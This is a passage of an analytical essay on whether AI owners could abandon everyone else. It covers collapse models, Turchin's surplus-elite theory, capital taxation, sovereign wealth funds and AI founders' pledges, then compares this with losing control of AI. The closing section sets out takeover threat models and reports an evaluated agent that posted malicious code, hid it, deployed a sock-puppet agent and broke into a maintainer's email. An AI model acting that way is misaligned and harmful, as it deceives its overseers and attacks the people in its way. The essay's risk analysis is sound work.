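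The model also has no governments, prices, unions or revolts. Commoners can't bargain for a smaller $\kappa$, and a shortage of workers doesn't raise their pay. Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and planned to let $\kappa$ change in later versions.

Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population Collapse in Elite-Dominated Societies*, proved that both classes always die out if the elites' population growth rate is never lower than the commoners' and elites depend entirely on food that commoners gather. This can happen even if each elite consumes only 1.5 times as much as a commoner, as in their example, because elites keep growing as a share of the population. When Akhavan and Yorke let some elites drop into the commoner class each year, the society could become stable. They note that many real societies limited the size of their elites by leaving a family's wealth to the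 eldest son.

Shillor and Ali Kadhim let people move in both directions between classes and separated renewable resources from fuels such as oil and coal. Depending on the parameters, their model society stabilized, oscillated or collapsed. When elites consumed more, the population went through larger swings before stabilizing and almost died out during them. Badoual and colleagues removed the class division to study the environment alone, and found that late action often prevented extinction if the damage to nature was reversible.

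These results make HANDY a poor guide to modern inequality, since there is no sign that billionaires will outnumber everyone else. Akhavan and Yorke suggest that a modified model could track each class's wealth instead of its size. That seems closer to the present, because billionaires' wealth has been growing faster than everyone else's. But HANDY treats wealth as something people consume, and most of a modern fortune is never consumed. A fortune held in shares doesn't use up grain or timber as an extra 75,000 people would.

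### If machines do the work

The Type-L collapse happens because the people who starve are the ones who produce the food. None of these papers models machines replacing those workers, so what follows is an inference from HANDY's equations, not a published result.

Suppose $M$ machines do all the work, each extracting as much as one commoner did, and the elite stops feeding the commoners. The equations for nature and wealth become:

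$$\dot{y} = \gamma y(\lambda - y) - \delta M y, \qquad \dot{w} = \delta M y - C_E$$

The number of commoners no longer appears in either equation. If commoners have no land of their own, they die at 7% a year and are born at 3%, so their number halves about every 17 years. Production doesn't fall, and the elite's store is larger than it would have been. The Type-L collapse no longer occurs, which leaves the abandonment scenario. Akhavan and Yorke come close to this point when they note that, without the assumption that elites depend on commoners for food, commoners could die out while the elite grew without limit, for instance if it had an unlimited outside source of food.

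The Type-N collapse remains, and it may become harder to reverse. Human workers stop extracting when they starve, which sometimes gives nature time to recover, but machines don't starve. If $\delta M$ is at least as large as $\gamma\lambda$, nature shrinks towards zero and never recovers while the machines are running. With the values from the first simulation, 75,000 machines would give the largest sustainable output, and 150,000 would eventually destroy the resource. Owners could switch some machines off, but they would have to notice the problem in time, and rivals would have to trust each other to do the same.

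The elite would also have to limit its numbers. The largest sustainable output could support only 500 people at 100 times subsistence. If their population kept growing by 2% a year, it would eventually reach 75,000, and they would be slightly hungry, as the commoners they replaced had been.

HANDY's argument that inequality destroys elites holds only if elites and commoners depend on each other, and AI is supposed to end that dependence. The argument would still apply if the machines needed human technicians, because the technicians would take the commoners' role. But if AI could replace everyone, only the environmental half of the argument would apply.

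### Turchin's surplus elites

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, thinks the danger to those in power comes mainly from people just below them. He uses "elite" more broadly than this report does, to include people with advanced degrees and good prospects of power, as well as owners and rulers.

In Turchin's theory, a crisis builds up when ordinary people's living standards stagnate or fall, which he calls popular immiseration, while society produces more ambitious, educated people than it has powerful positions to give them. Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites", who turn against the system and organise everyone else's discontent. He thinks both conditions are necessary, because poor people without leaders and organisation rarely overthrow anyone. He says American workers without degrees have had stagnant real wages since the late 1970s but, lacking such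 leaders, have been reduced to voting for populists.

Turchin also uses the example of horses, but draws a different lesson. Horses had no social power, so nobody had to fear a rebellion when they were sent to slaughter. People without degrees have some power, and unemployed lawyers have much more, because they know how to organise and often know people in politics. The revolutionary leaders Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers.

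In a short letter to *Nature* in 2010, Turchin wrote that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe, citing stagnating wages, a surplus of graduates and rising public debt. He also noted that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested another peak around 2020.

Ten years later, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev tested this forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020). Using a database of political events, they found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. The forecast was right that unrest would rise, and its date closely matched the American protests of 2020.

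It is less clear how much this supports the theory. Turchin was scoring his own forecast, and he had not specified in it how much unrest would count as success. If unrest rises in half of all decades whether or not the theory is true, a correct forecast can at most double the odds that it is true, which would raise a 20% probability to about 33%. The forecast deserves some extra credit for its date, but the 2020 protests followed a pandemic and a police killing that Turchin did not predict in his letter. He regards such events as triggers, which lead to serious unrest only when the underlying pressure is already high. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. The wider statistical evidence on inequality and conflict is also mixed.

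After ChatGPT appeared, Turchin argued that AI would be more destabilising than earlier automation because it threatens people with advanced degrees. He is particularly worried about new law graduates. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Starting salaries have split into two groups, with about a quarter of those reported near $190,000 and about half near $60,000. Many lower-paid graduates owe $160,000 or more. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. If nothing is done, he expects a "huge destabilizing shock" within roughly a decade, and says similar cases have usually ended in revolution or civil war.

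There are reasons to expect something milder. A reader objected that the United States has neither a large group of angry young people nor a revolutionary vision of a better future. Turchin agreed about the young people, since the most recent youth bulge peaked in the late 2010s, but thought a youth bulge was not the most important driver. Surplus lawyers might also retrain or accept ordinary jobs, though this would be harder if AI were taking those jobs too.

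Turchin's argument is more relevant to AI than HANDY is, because it doesn't assume that elites need anyone's labour. In his account, dismissing educated workers creates the threat. His argument also concerns the transition, when AI can already do much of a lawyer's job but owners still rely on human soldiers, police and engineers. An elite could lose power in those years even if full automation would later have made it safe.

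The theory is less reassuring about what would happen afterwards. Turchin measures political stress by multiplying the potential for mass unrest, the potential for conflict among elites, and the financial distress of the state. A government rich from taxing AI companies would score low on the third, which would keep the product down even if the first two were high. Counter-elites also usually want to take over the system. If they won, a new group might own the machines and need everyone else just as little.

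### Kemp and the historical record

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, uses the word "Goliath" in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) for a society organised by domination, in which a few people control the labour and energy of the rest. He thinks such societies arose where rulers could seize and store food such as grain, monopolise weapons, and stop people from leaving. As elites take more, he argues, they fight each other over the spoils, corruption spreads, ordinary people become poorer and less healthy, and the land deteriorates. These changes leave the society too fragile to survive a drought, an invasion or an epidemic it could once have withstood.

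Kemp also argues that collapse was often good for ordinary people, who escaped taxes and forced labour. He notes that people grew taller after the fall of Rome. On this account, elites were the main losers. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse for everyone, because states have nuclear weapons and few people could now feed themselves.

Historians had given reasons to doubt parts of this story before the book came out. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), describes how material comfort fell so steeply after the end of Roman rule that even tiled roofs became rare. Walter Scheidel, in *The Great Leveler* (2017), finds that inequality tends to rise during long periods of stability and that collapse is one of the few things that reduce it sharply. High inequality before a collapse may therefore partly be a sign that the society had already lasted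 a long time.

Almost every large premodern state was very unequal, so the fact that collapsed states were unequal does not show that inequality contributed to their collapse. If 95% of all such states were very unequal, about 95% of those that collapsed would have been too, even if inequality had no effect. To show that it matters, researchers would have to find that more unequal states fell sooner than less unequal ones facing similar shocks.

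Scheidel's evidence supports one part of the case, that elites have generally lost a great deal when states collapsed, because their wealth consisted of offices, rents and land that only the state could protect. It doesn't establish whether an owner with robot guards would depend on the state in the same way.

### Losing the customers

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul (2025), considers elites who need other people as customers. In his model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities and adding luxuries as they can afford them. Each good has an owner, or "oligarch", who can mass-produce it cheaply but has to pay skilled workers to run the business, so mass production is worthwhile only if enough people buy the good.

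AI then replaces all the skilled workers. This saves each owner money, but it also eliminates the middle class that bought the luxuries. Manual workers keep their jobs and wages. If $l$ is the manual wage, $c_O$ the price of each good, $c_N$ the cost of mass-producing it and $\tau$ the tax on profits that pays for a basic income, the number of goods people can afford is:

$$j^* = \frac{l}{c_O(1-\tau) + c_N\tau}$$

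This example uses invented numbers to show who gains and who loses. Manual workers earn $100, and each good costs $4 to make and sells for $10. Before AI, 40% of workers are skilled and earn $50 more, so they each buy 15 goods while everyone else buys 10. Profits are given after tax, per worker in the whole economy.

| | Before AI | AI, no tax | AI, 50% tax on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of a worker | $100 or $150 | $100 | $143 |
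| Mass-produced goods | 15 | 10 | 14.3 |
| Profit from good 5 (a necessity) | $4.67 | $6 | $3 |
| Profit from good 12 (a luxury) | $1.07 | $0 | $3 |
| Total profits | $52 | $60 | $43 |

The makers of luxuries are ruined if AI arrives without redistribution. They would gladly pay a tax that gave people enough money to buy their products. If the state couldn't collect enough tax, they would prefer to block AI and keep the middle class employed. Saint-Paul calls this "post-Fordism", after Henry Ford's policy of paying higher wages.

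The makers of necessities want neither, because everyone buys their products anyway. In this example they gain $13.33 from untaxed AI, while the makers of luxuries lose $5.33. If policy goes to whoever offers politicians the most, the makers of necessities win, and there is no basic income. Saint-Paul proves that in his model, owners' total profits are always higher with AI and no redistribution than without AI. Owners would block AI only if they expected a high enough tax to come with it, about 28% or more in this example. The one exception he finds is that if owners also value staying in business for its own sake, the makers of luxuries may be willing to pay enough to stop AI.

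So the model supports the idea of shared ruin less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Some owners lose everything, but owners as a group get richer while most people get poorer. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, reaches a similar result with a model in which a single firm is both the only seller and the only employer, and automation raises its profit while reducing the economy's total output. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes how the economy could also shrink if income moved from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners who already have most of what they want.

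Saint-Paul's workers also keep their manual wages, so they can still buy necessities. If robots took those jobs too, nobody outside the elite would have anything to spend, and every mass market would disappear. That would ruin owners whose wealth depended on selling to the public, but not those who could live like Carvalho's self-sufficient household or join his club of families.

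## The case that the gains from AI will be shared

Owners who need neither workers nor customers might still support everyone else if goods were so abundant that doing so cost them almost nothing. This argument would hold even if nobody earned a wage. Many optimists also expect people to keep earning wages, because hiring someone can be profitable even when a machine is better at everything.

### What 5% of a much richer world would buy

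World output in 2026 will be about $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, according to projections in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Suppose AI multiplies this by ten, and the owners give 5% of the result to everyone equally. With a world population of 8.3 billion, the payment is:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 10 \times \$126.3 \text{ trillion}}{8.3 \text{ billion}} \approx \$7{,}600 \text{ per person per year}$$

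Money goes further in poor countries, so we can also adjust for prices. World output is then $222.8 trillion, and the payment is about $13,400 a year, or $37 a day, which is 17 times the $2.15 poverty line. The owners would keep the other 95% of output, or nine and a half times what the world produces today. If output grew a hundredfold, the same payment would take 0.5% of it.

In the earlier inequality, abundance makes $C$, the cost of supporting people, so small that even slight concern for their welfare could outweigh it. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi doubts much else about this kind of future but agrees that a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort, if someone could enforce it.

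The payment would look less generous in rich countries. At market exchange rates, it is roughly a third of the average American retiree's Social Security benefit. An American who lost a typical salary and received only this payment would be much poorer, unless AI also made most of what they bought far cheaper.

Land is harder to share cheaply, because AI can't make much more of it. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, people who receive 5% of all income get the use of 5% of the land by value, however rich the world becomes. That isn't catastrophic if they only miss out on luxuries such as beach houses, but it is serious if data centres, solar farms and robot factories compete for the land and energy that people need for food. The payment could then rise every year and still buy less to eat. This is the scarcity in Frase's worst scenario, and it would make sharing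 expensive.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives reasons to think this is a long way off. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

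Rulers who can easily afford to share wealth may still not do so. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had an autocrat who ruled for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. *The Intelligence Curse* cites this comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers share oil money mainly when they feel threatened.

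Generous owners could also change their minds or leave their property to less generous heirs. Zvi thinks support for people with no leverage is charity, whether it is a government payment or a donation. The optimists therefore need to explain why people would keep their leverage.

### Voters and rival elites

In a democracy, people without wages could still vote to tax the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel think automation would make this easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments hold back from heavy taxes partly because people might work less or start fewer businesses, and this would matter less if machines did the work. People also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

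The financial firm Citadel made a similar assumption when it disputed a forecast that AI would cause consumer spending to collapse. It expected democracies to change their taxes and regulations to prevent the worst outcomes. Nolan objects in *Capitalists Implicitly Expect Us to Save Them From Themselves* that the people offering this reassurance are also spending money to prevent those changes. Citadel's owner is one of the biggest Republican donors, and OpenAI's president is one of the biggest donors to Donald Trump's super PAC. Donors have many motives, and someone who opposes a tax rise today might accept one if a third of the country were out of work. Still, it is awkward for the optimists that their forecast depends on these donors failing to block the changes.

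However, the donors don't all want the same things. Rival elites have often competed for public support, as British parties did when they extended the vote, and AI companies need the public's permission for much of what they build. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) notes that by August 2026 both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas had called for a halt to new data centres. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation. If so, they have a selfish reason to share, which is probably more dependable than kindness. But that reason disappears if voters can no longer block a data centre or pass a law. Rival owners might then compete for the support of whoever controls the automated police instead of the public's.

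Trammell and Patel accept that people would lose the power that comes from being needed for production, but reply that the ability to cause destruction also gives people power. They argue that a society could deliberately keep enough of this power widely spread to give everyone a say. This is one of their essay's weaker arguments. Their example is engineered viruses, which a reader pointed out threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared such weapons would also have a reason to want fewer people free.

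### Norway's oil fund

Norway is the best example of institutions that survived a windfall. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and working courts, when it discovered oil in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad. The fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when *The Intelligence Curse* came out in 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Under a guideline from 2001, governments aim to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they now put at 3% a year. That comes to about $9,000 per person a year, which goes into the government's budget instead of to individuals.

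Norway shows that a democracy can take most of a huge windfall and save it for everyone. But Norwegians kept their leverage because they went on working, paying income tax and serving in the army, so their example doesn't show whether voters could control a windfall that had made their labour worthless. An oil company also can't move an oil field to a country with lower taxes, whereas an AI company can put its next data centre almost anywhere with enough electricity.

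Alaska's oil fund is less secure. The state constitution requires Alaska to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, but it doesn't guarantee the yearly dividend that residents receive from the fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaskans can respond to such a cut by voting out the governor, which people who had lost political power as well as their wages could not do.

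### Trammell and Patel on taxing capital

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right once machines can do all work.

Their reason is that capital has so far needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich bought more hammers, the return on each hammer fell and the wages of people who could use them rose. Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In the standard textbook case, where $\sigma$ is constant:

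$$\frac{\text{capital's share of income}}{\text{labour's share of income}} = B\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $B$ is a constant. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 6%. If $\sigma$ is 2, it rises to 68%, and another tenfold increase takes it to 87%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the United States. They expect advanced AI and robots to change that, so that nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

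Income would then be at least as unequal as the ownership of capital. They put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The gap could also keep growing. A family whose wealth grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's would multiply its relative wealth about sevenfold in a century. The rich may well earn higher returns, because private companies, which most people can't invest in, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

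Poor countries face a further problem because they have been catching up by giving modern equipment to workers who lacked it, which would stop helping once the equipment needed no workers. If every country's output rose tenfold and each shared 5% of it with its own residents only, people would receive half of their country's present output per person, or roughly $45,000 in the United States and less than $500 in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The gains would therefore have to be shared across borders, and voters in the countries that own the machines would have to approve that.

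Trammell and Patel conclude that limiting inequality would require a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people care less about money they leave behind than about money they spend. They accept two large costs:

- The tax would slow growth, because in an automated economy growth comes mainly from reinvesting profits.
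- Capital would move to wherever taxes were lowest. If capital earns 5% a year, investors who put all new money into the lower-tax of two equal countries take about a decade to build up twice as much there. If it earns 100%, they need less than a year.

A tax on land and other natural resources would avoid both problems, since nobody can move land abroad or stop producing it. Trammell and Patel reject this as a way to limit inequality, because it can't raise more than the 5% or so of income that natural resources earn. But by the cheap-generosity calculation, 5% would be enough to keep everyone out of poverty. Governments could not collect the full 5% in practice, because it is hard to separate the value of land from the value of what people have built on it. Even so, preventing poverty is a much easier goal than stopping a few families from owning nearly everything.

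The economist Brian Albrecht gives the most detailed reply in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He agrees that capital's share of income could rise a lot but thinks a share of 100% requires extreme assumptions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must grow without limit. For capital to keep growing, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly, so he suggests a loss of 30% a year, plus 3% for savers. Machines would then have to earn 33% a year forever, however many there were. If they didn't, capital would stop growing, perhaps with 20% or 30% of income still going to workers. In an economy ten times larger, a 20% share would still be over three times today's total wages.

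Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying a capital tax. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they invest less until the return before tax rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have less equipment, so their wages fall. Suppose national income is $100 billion, of which $80 billion goes to capital. A 1% tax on capital income would raise about $0.8 billion, and in his baseline model it would eventually reduce total wages by about the same amount. Workers who received all the revenue would roughly break even on a small tax and lose on a large one, because the economy would shrink.

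This is a good argument against heavy capital taxes during a transition in which most people still earn wages. It is much weaker once they don't, because people without wages have none to lose and would gain from any payment the tax funded. The two essays are partly about different periods, and a government could reasonably tax capital lightly at first and more heavily later, though voters would have to keep their power in the meantime.

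Another economist, Tom Holden, whom Zvi quotes, would tax consumption instead, since what people consume matters more than what they own. A flat consumption tax that funded an equal payment to everyone would not discourage saving. Trammell and Patel accepted this in a note added in January 2026, but warned that ownership would still become completely concentrated. Zvi wouldn't mind someone else owning a galaxy if he himself had a thousand times his present wealth and could enjoy it in peace. But he worries that great wealth turns into power, which the wealthy could use to repeal the tax.

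### What the rich want and what they give

*Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013) reports interviews with 83 people in the Chicago area, most of them in or near the richest 1%. Only 17% thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the general public, and 43% thought it should make sure that nobody lacks food, clothing or shelter, compared with 68% of the public. The sample was small and came from one city, but the gaps are large.

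The question about food is more relevant here because it concerns a minimum, not equality. Most of these wealthy people still didn't think providing that minimum was the government's job. Some may have preferred private charity, and all of them answered at a time when most poor adults could look for work, so we can't know from the survey what they would say if nobody could.

In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Raymond Fisman and colleagues had Yale Law School students divide real money between themselves and an anonymous person, varying how much the other person received for each dollar given up. The students put more weight on their own payoff than a broad sample of Americans did. They also cared much more about maximising the total than about equalising the shares. About 80% of them favoured efficiency in this sense, compared with roughly half of the broader sample.

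Such people may give readily when giving does a lot of good at little cost, which mildly supports the argument from abundance. But they would probably dislike a tax that slowed growth, the kind Trammell and Patel think is necessary. The subjects were also law students dividing small sums, and billionaires may behave differently.

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, offers evidence about actual billionaires. Signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but the promise is not legally binding. In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, judged that only one living couple among the original American signers had met the pledge, and that 8 of the 22 American signers who had died had met it. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires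 had almost quadrupled their combined wealth. The investor Peter Thiel reportedly urged Elon Musk to leave the pledge (Fortune, 2026).

The promise allows signers to give in their wills, so those still living haven't broken it, and many have given away billions. But someone who gives away 5% of a fortune each year while it grows by 10% gets richer every year. If AI raises returns as much as Trammell and Patel expect, ordinary philanthropy would fall further behind the growth of large fortunes.

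### Promises and binding rules in late 2026

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their personal equity, which is more than the Giving Pledge asks. That share was worth nearly $80 billion at the company's last private valuation (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the price of its stock market debut in November. The company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

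The founders could keep their promise in full and still control the company, because a single share gives their holding company 50.1% of the vote. That vote covers almost everything except the choice of most directors, whom a separate trust elects. Lichtenberg reported in October that the founders lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Giving away the shares would therefore reduce their wealth but not their power over the AI, and that power matters more to anyone worried about being abandoned. Their defenders could reasonably reply that founders who give away 80% of their shares may use that power better than ordinary investors would.

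Anthropic has already put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund, though the company owns the fund and has announced no timetable for paying anything out. Employees have also pledged shares, which the company will match. At the November offering price, the fund, the employees' pledges, the match and the founders' pledge come to about $248 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $30 to everyone in the world. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI share sales to create the world's largest charitable organisations, so even record-breaking charity, at $30 a person, would fall far short of $7,600 a year. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) describes Musk's promise of $10 billion in shares for American children, which would come to about $140 per child.

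When OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. If AGI had come to dominate the economy, most of the profit would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead. That stake is still very large, and it is property rather than a pledge. But OpenAI had not yet made extreme profits when it dropped its best-known commitment to share them.

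Governments could impose rules that companies can't drop. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The stock would go into a public fund that paid dividends and helped finance housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and would pay each American about $1,000 a year at first (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). That payment is small, but it would grow with the companies, and the public would get voting rights as well as income. A one-time tax on existing shares is also harder for owners to avoid than a yearly tax, although investors who feared a second one might start their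 next company abroad.

The bill is only a proposal, as is the National AI Dividend Fund that Byrne, a British MP, wants. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are too unlike oil producers for such funds to work well. Ordinary corporate taxes already apply to AI companies, including the 21% federal tax on profits in the United States. The nearest thing to Trammell and Patel's global tax is a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021. But in June 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main provisions, and most leading AI companies are American.

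## How the scenario differs from losing control of AI

Taxes, pledges and public wealth funds can share the gains from AI only if the people who own AI also control it, and many AI safety researchers doubt that they will. If those researchers are right, arguing over the profits distracts from the main danger. Carvalho thinks instead that the fear of losing control of AI distracts from the danger posed by the elite who will control it. He retells an episode of the series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt bargains its way to supreme power over the United States. Most viewers would take the yogurt to stand for AI, but he suggests that it could also stand for that elite, whose rule "may not be much better than AI Armageddon".

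### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019 most analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that someone uses the technology unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make harmful choices. Their example was European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to start the war and widen it, even though the trains worked properly and nobody misused them.

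Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks by imagining that one person had behaved differently. Misuse may never happen if a terrorist loses interest, and an accident may never happen if an engineer is more careful. With a structural risk, the danger stays about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

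They list job losses and monopolies among the possible structural harms of AI, and the abandonment version of the withdrawal scenario mostly belongs with these. If one factory owner refuses to replace her staff with AI, cheaper rivals take her customers and the staff lose their jobs anyway. But if only a few people owned nearly everything, a single generous owner could change the outcome. If an elite ordered the killing that Frase imagines, that would be misuse.

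Most disasters have more than one kind of cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad while the chief executive was considering closing their unit. Commercial pressure could similarly lead to a technical failure that causes loss of control. So a race between companies or countries could cause either loss of control or elite withdrawal, and a rule that slowed everyone down might reduce both risks.

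### A comparison

| | Loss of control | Elite withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acts?** | AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend | Owners or rulers pursuing their own interests |
| **Who ends up in charge?** | AI systems | A small group of people |
| **Must the AI disobey?** | Yes, in the usual version | No, it has to obey its owners |
| **How fast is it?** | Days to years for a takeover, decades for a gradual loss | Probably years or decades |
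| **Who is harmed?** | Everyone, including the owners | Everyone except the owners, if their insulation works |
| **Can people reverse it?** | Probably not, because capable AI could resist | Possibly, while they still have votes, land or weapons |

The row on disobedience matters most because it shows that reducing one danger can increase the other. Research that makes AI follow its owner's wishes protects against loss of control, but it also makes withdrawal feasible, since owners can't rely on machines that disobey them.

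The trade-off is easy to see in a simple model. Let $a$ be the chance that highly capable AI obeys its owners, $w$ the chance of a catastrophic withdrawal if it does, and $c$ the chance of a catastrophic loss of control if it doesn't. The total risk is:

$$P = aw + (1-a)c$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $w$ is 10% and $c$ is 80%. If alignment has a 50% chance of working, the total risk is 45%, of which withdrawal contributes 5 percentage points. If research raises that chance to 90%, the total risk falls to 17%, but withdrawal now contributes 9 points and is the larger danger. Better alignment is still well worth having, as it is whenever $w$ is smaller than $c$, but it doesn't solve the problem of who gives the AI its orders.

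A reader of Drago and Laine's work on the intelligence curse suggested that the trade-off could be avoided by aligning AI with human values in general, so that it would refuse to help an elite abandon people. Drago replied that such a system would be hard to sell to the companies most likely to concentrate power. Another reader pointed out that people disagree about which values are right, and that a mistake might be impossible to undo once a very powerful system had adopted it.

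A more modest idea is to build AI that obeys its owner only within the law. This might prevent a coup or a massacre, but most steps in a withdrawal are legal. An owner can dismiss staff, buy robots and move to an island, and a law-abiding AI would help with all of it.

Drago and Laine want safety measures that don't give a few people control of AI, and they want AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. Their worry about central control is reasonable, because locking the most capable systems inside one heavily guarded project might keep them from leaking but would give whoever ran the project enormous power over everyone else. It is less clear whether anyone can build the tools for workers. One sympathetic reader found it hard to think of a single example, and a tool that watches an expert at work may well collect the data needed to automate the job.

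### Would there be an elite left?

Several readers told Drago and Laine that they were worrying about the wrong thing. One thought the series assumed AI would stop improving after it could do every job but before it became dangerous. If AI can run the whole economy, this reader argued, it can also do everything weapons makers do, and companies will keep making it more capable without understanding how it works. Nobody would be able to control the resulting systems, which would "get rid of us", owners included. Another reader expected AI to kill everyone within one to five years of becoming cheaper and better than human workers.

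Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. They argue that AI able to match people in every area would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans at everything, including science and war. After decades below professional level, programs that play the board game Go went in a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Bensinger and colleagues expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to pursue the wrong goals, and human extinction to follow. On this view, an elite would have few or no years to live comfortably on obedient machines.

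Paul Christiano made one of the most prominent statements of this view in November 2026. He helped invent a standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his warning in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that even the American president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) adds that he called the odds "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thinks many people might die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if nobody could keep the environment habitable.

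If humans lost control of AI, a billionaire would be no better placed than the president. Money is a claim that courts and other people honour, and an AI system that had escaped human control would have no reason to honour it. A private estate would be especially exposed if the same kind of AI controlled its doors, water and guards.

Christiano also described an incident from earlier in the year, when the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude. To complete a task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a maintainer stood in its way, it hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to argue its side, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent was pursuing a task someone had given it, so this isn't evidence that it was seeking power. But an owner who had replaced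 all the guards with machines would have good reason to worry about agents that treat people as obstacles.

In their reply, Drago and Laine agree that nobody will suffer from the intelligence curse if a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2027. But they argue that this might not happen, in which case someone could use AI to stage a coup, or people could lose their economic role within a few years. They also deny that their argument requires AI to stop improving, since jobs that machines have taken don't come back when the machines get better.

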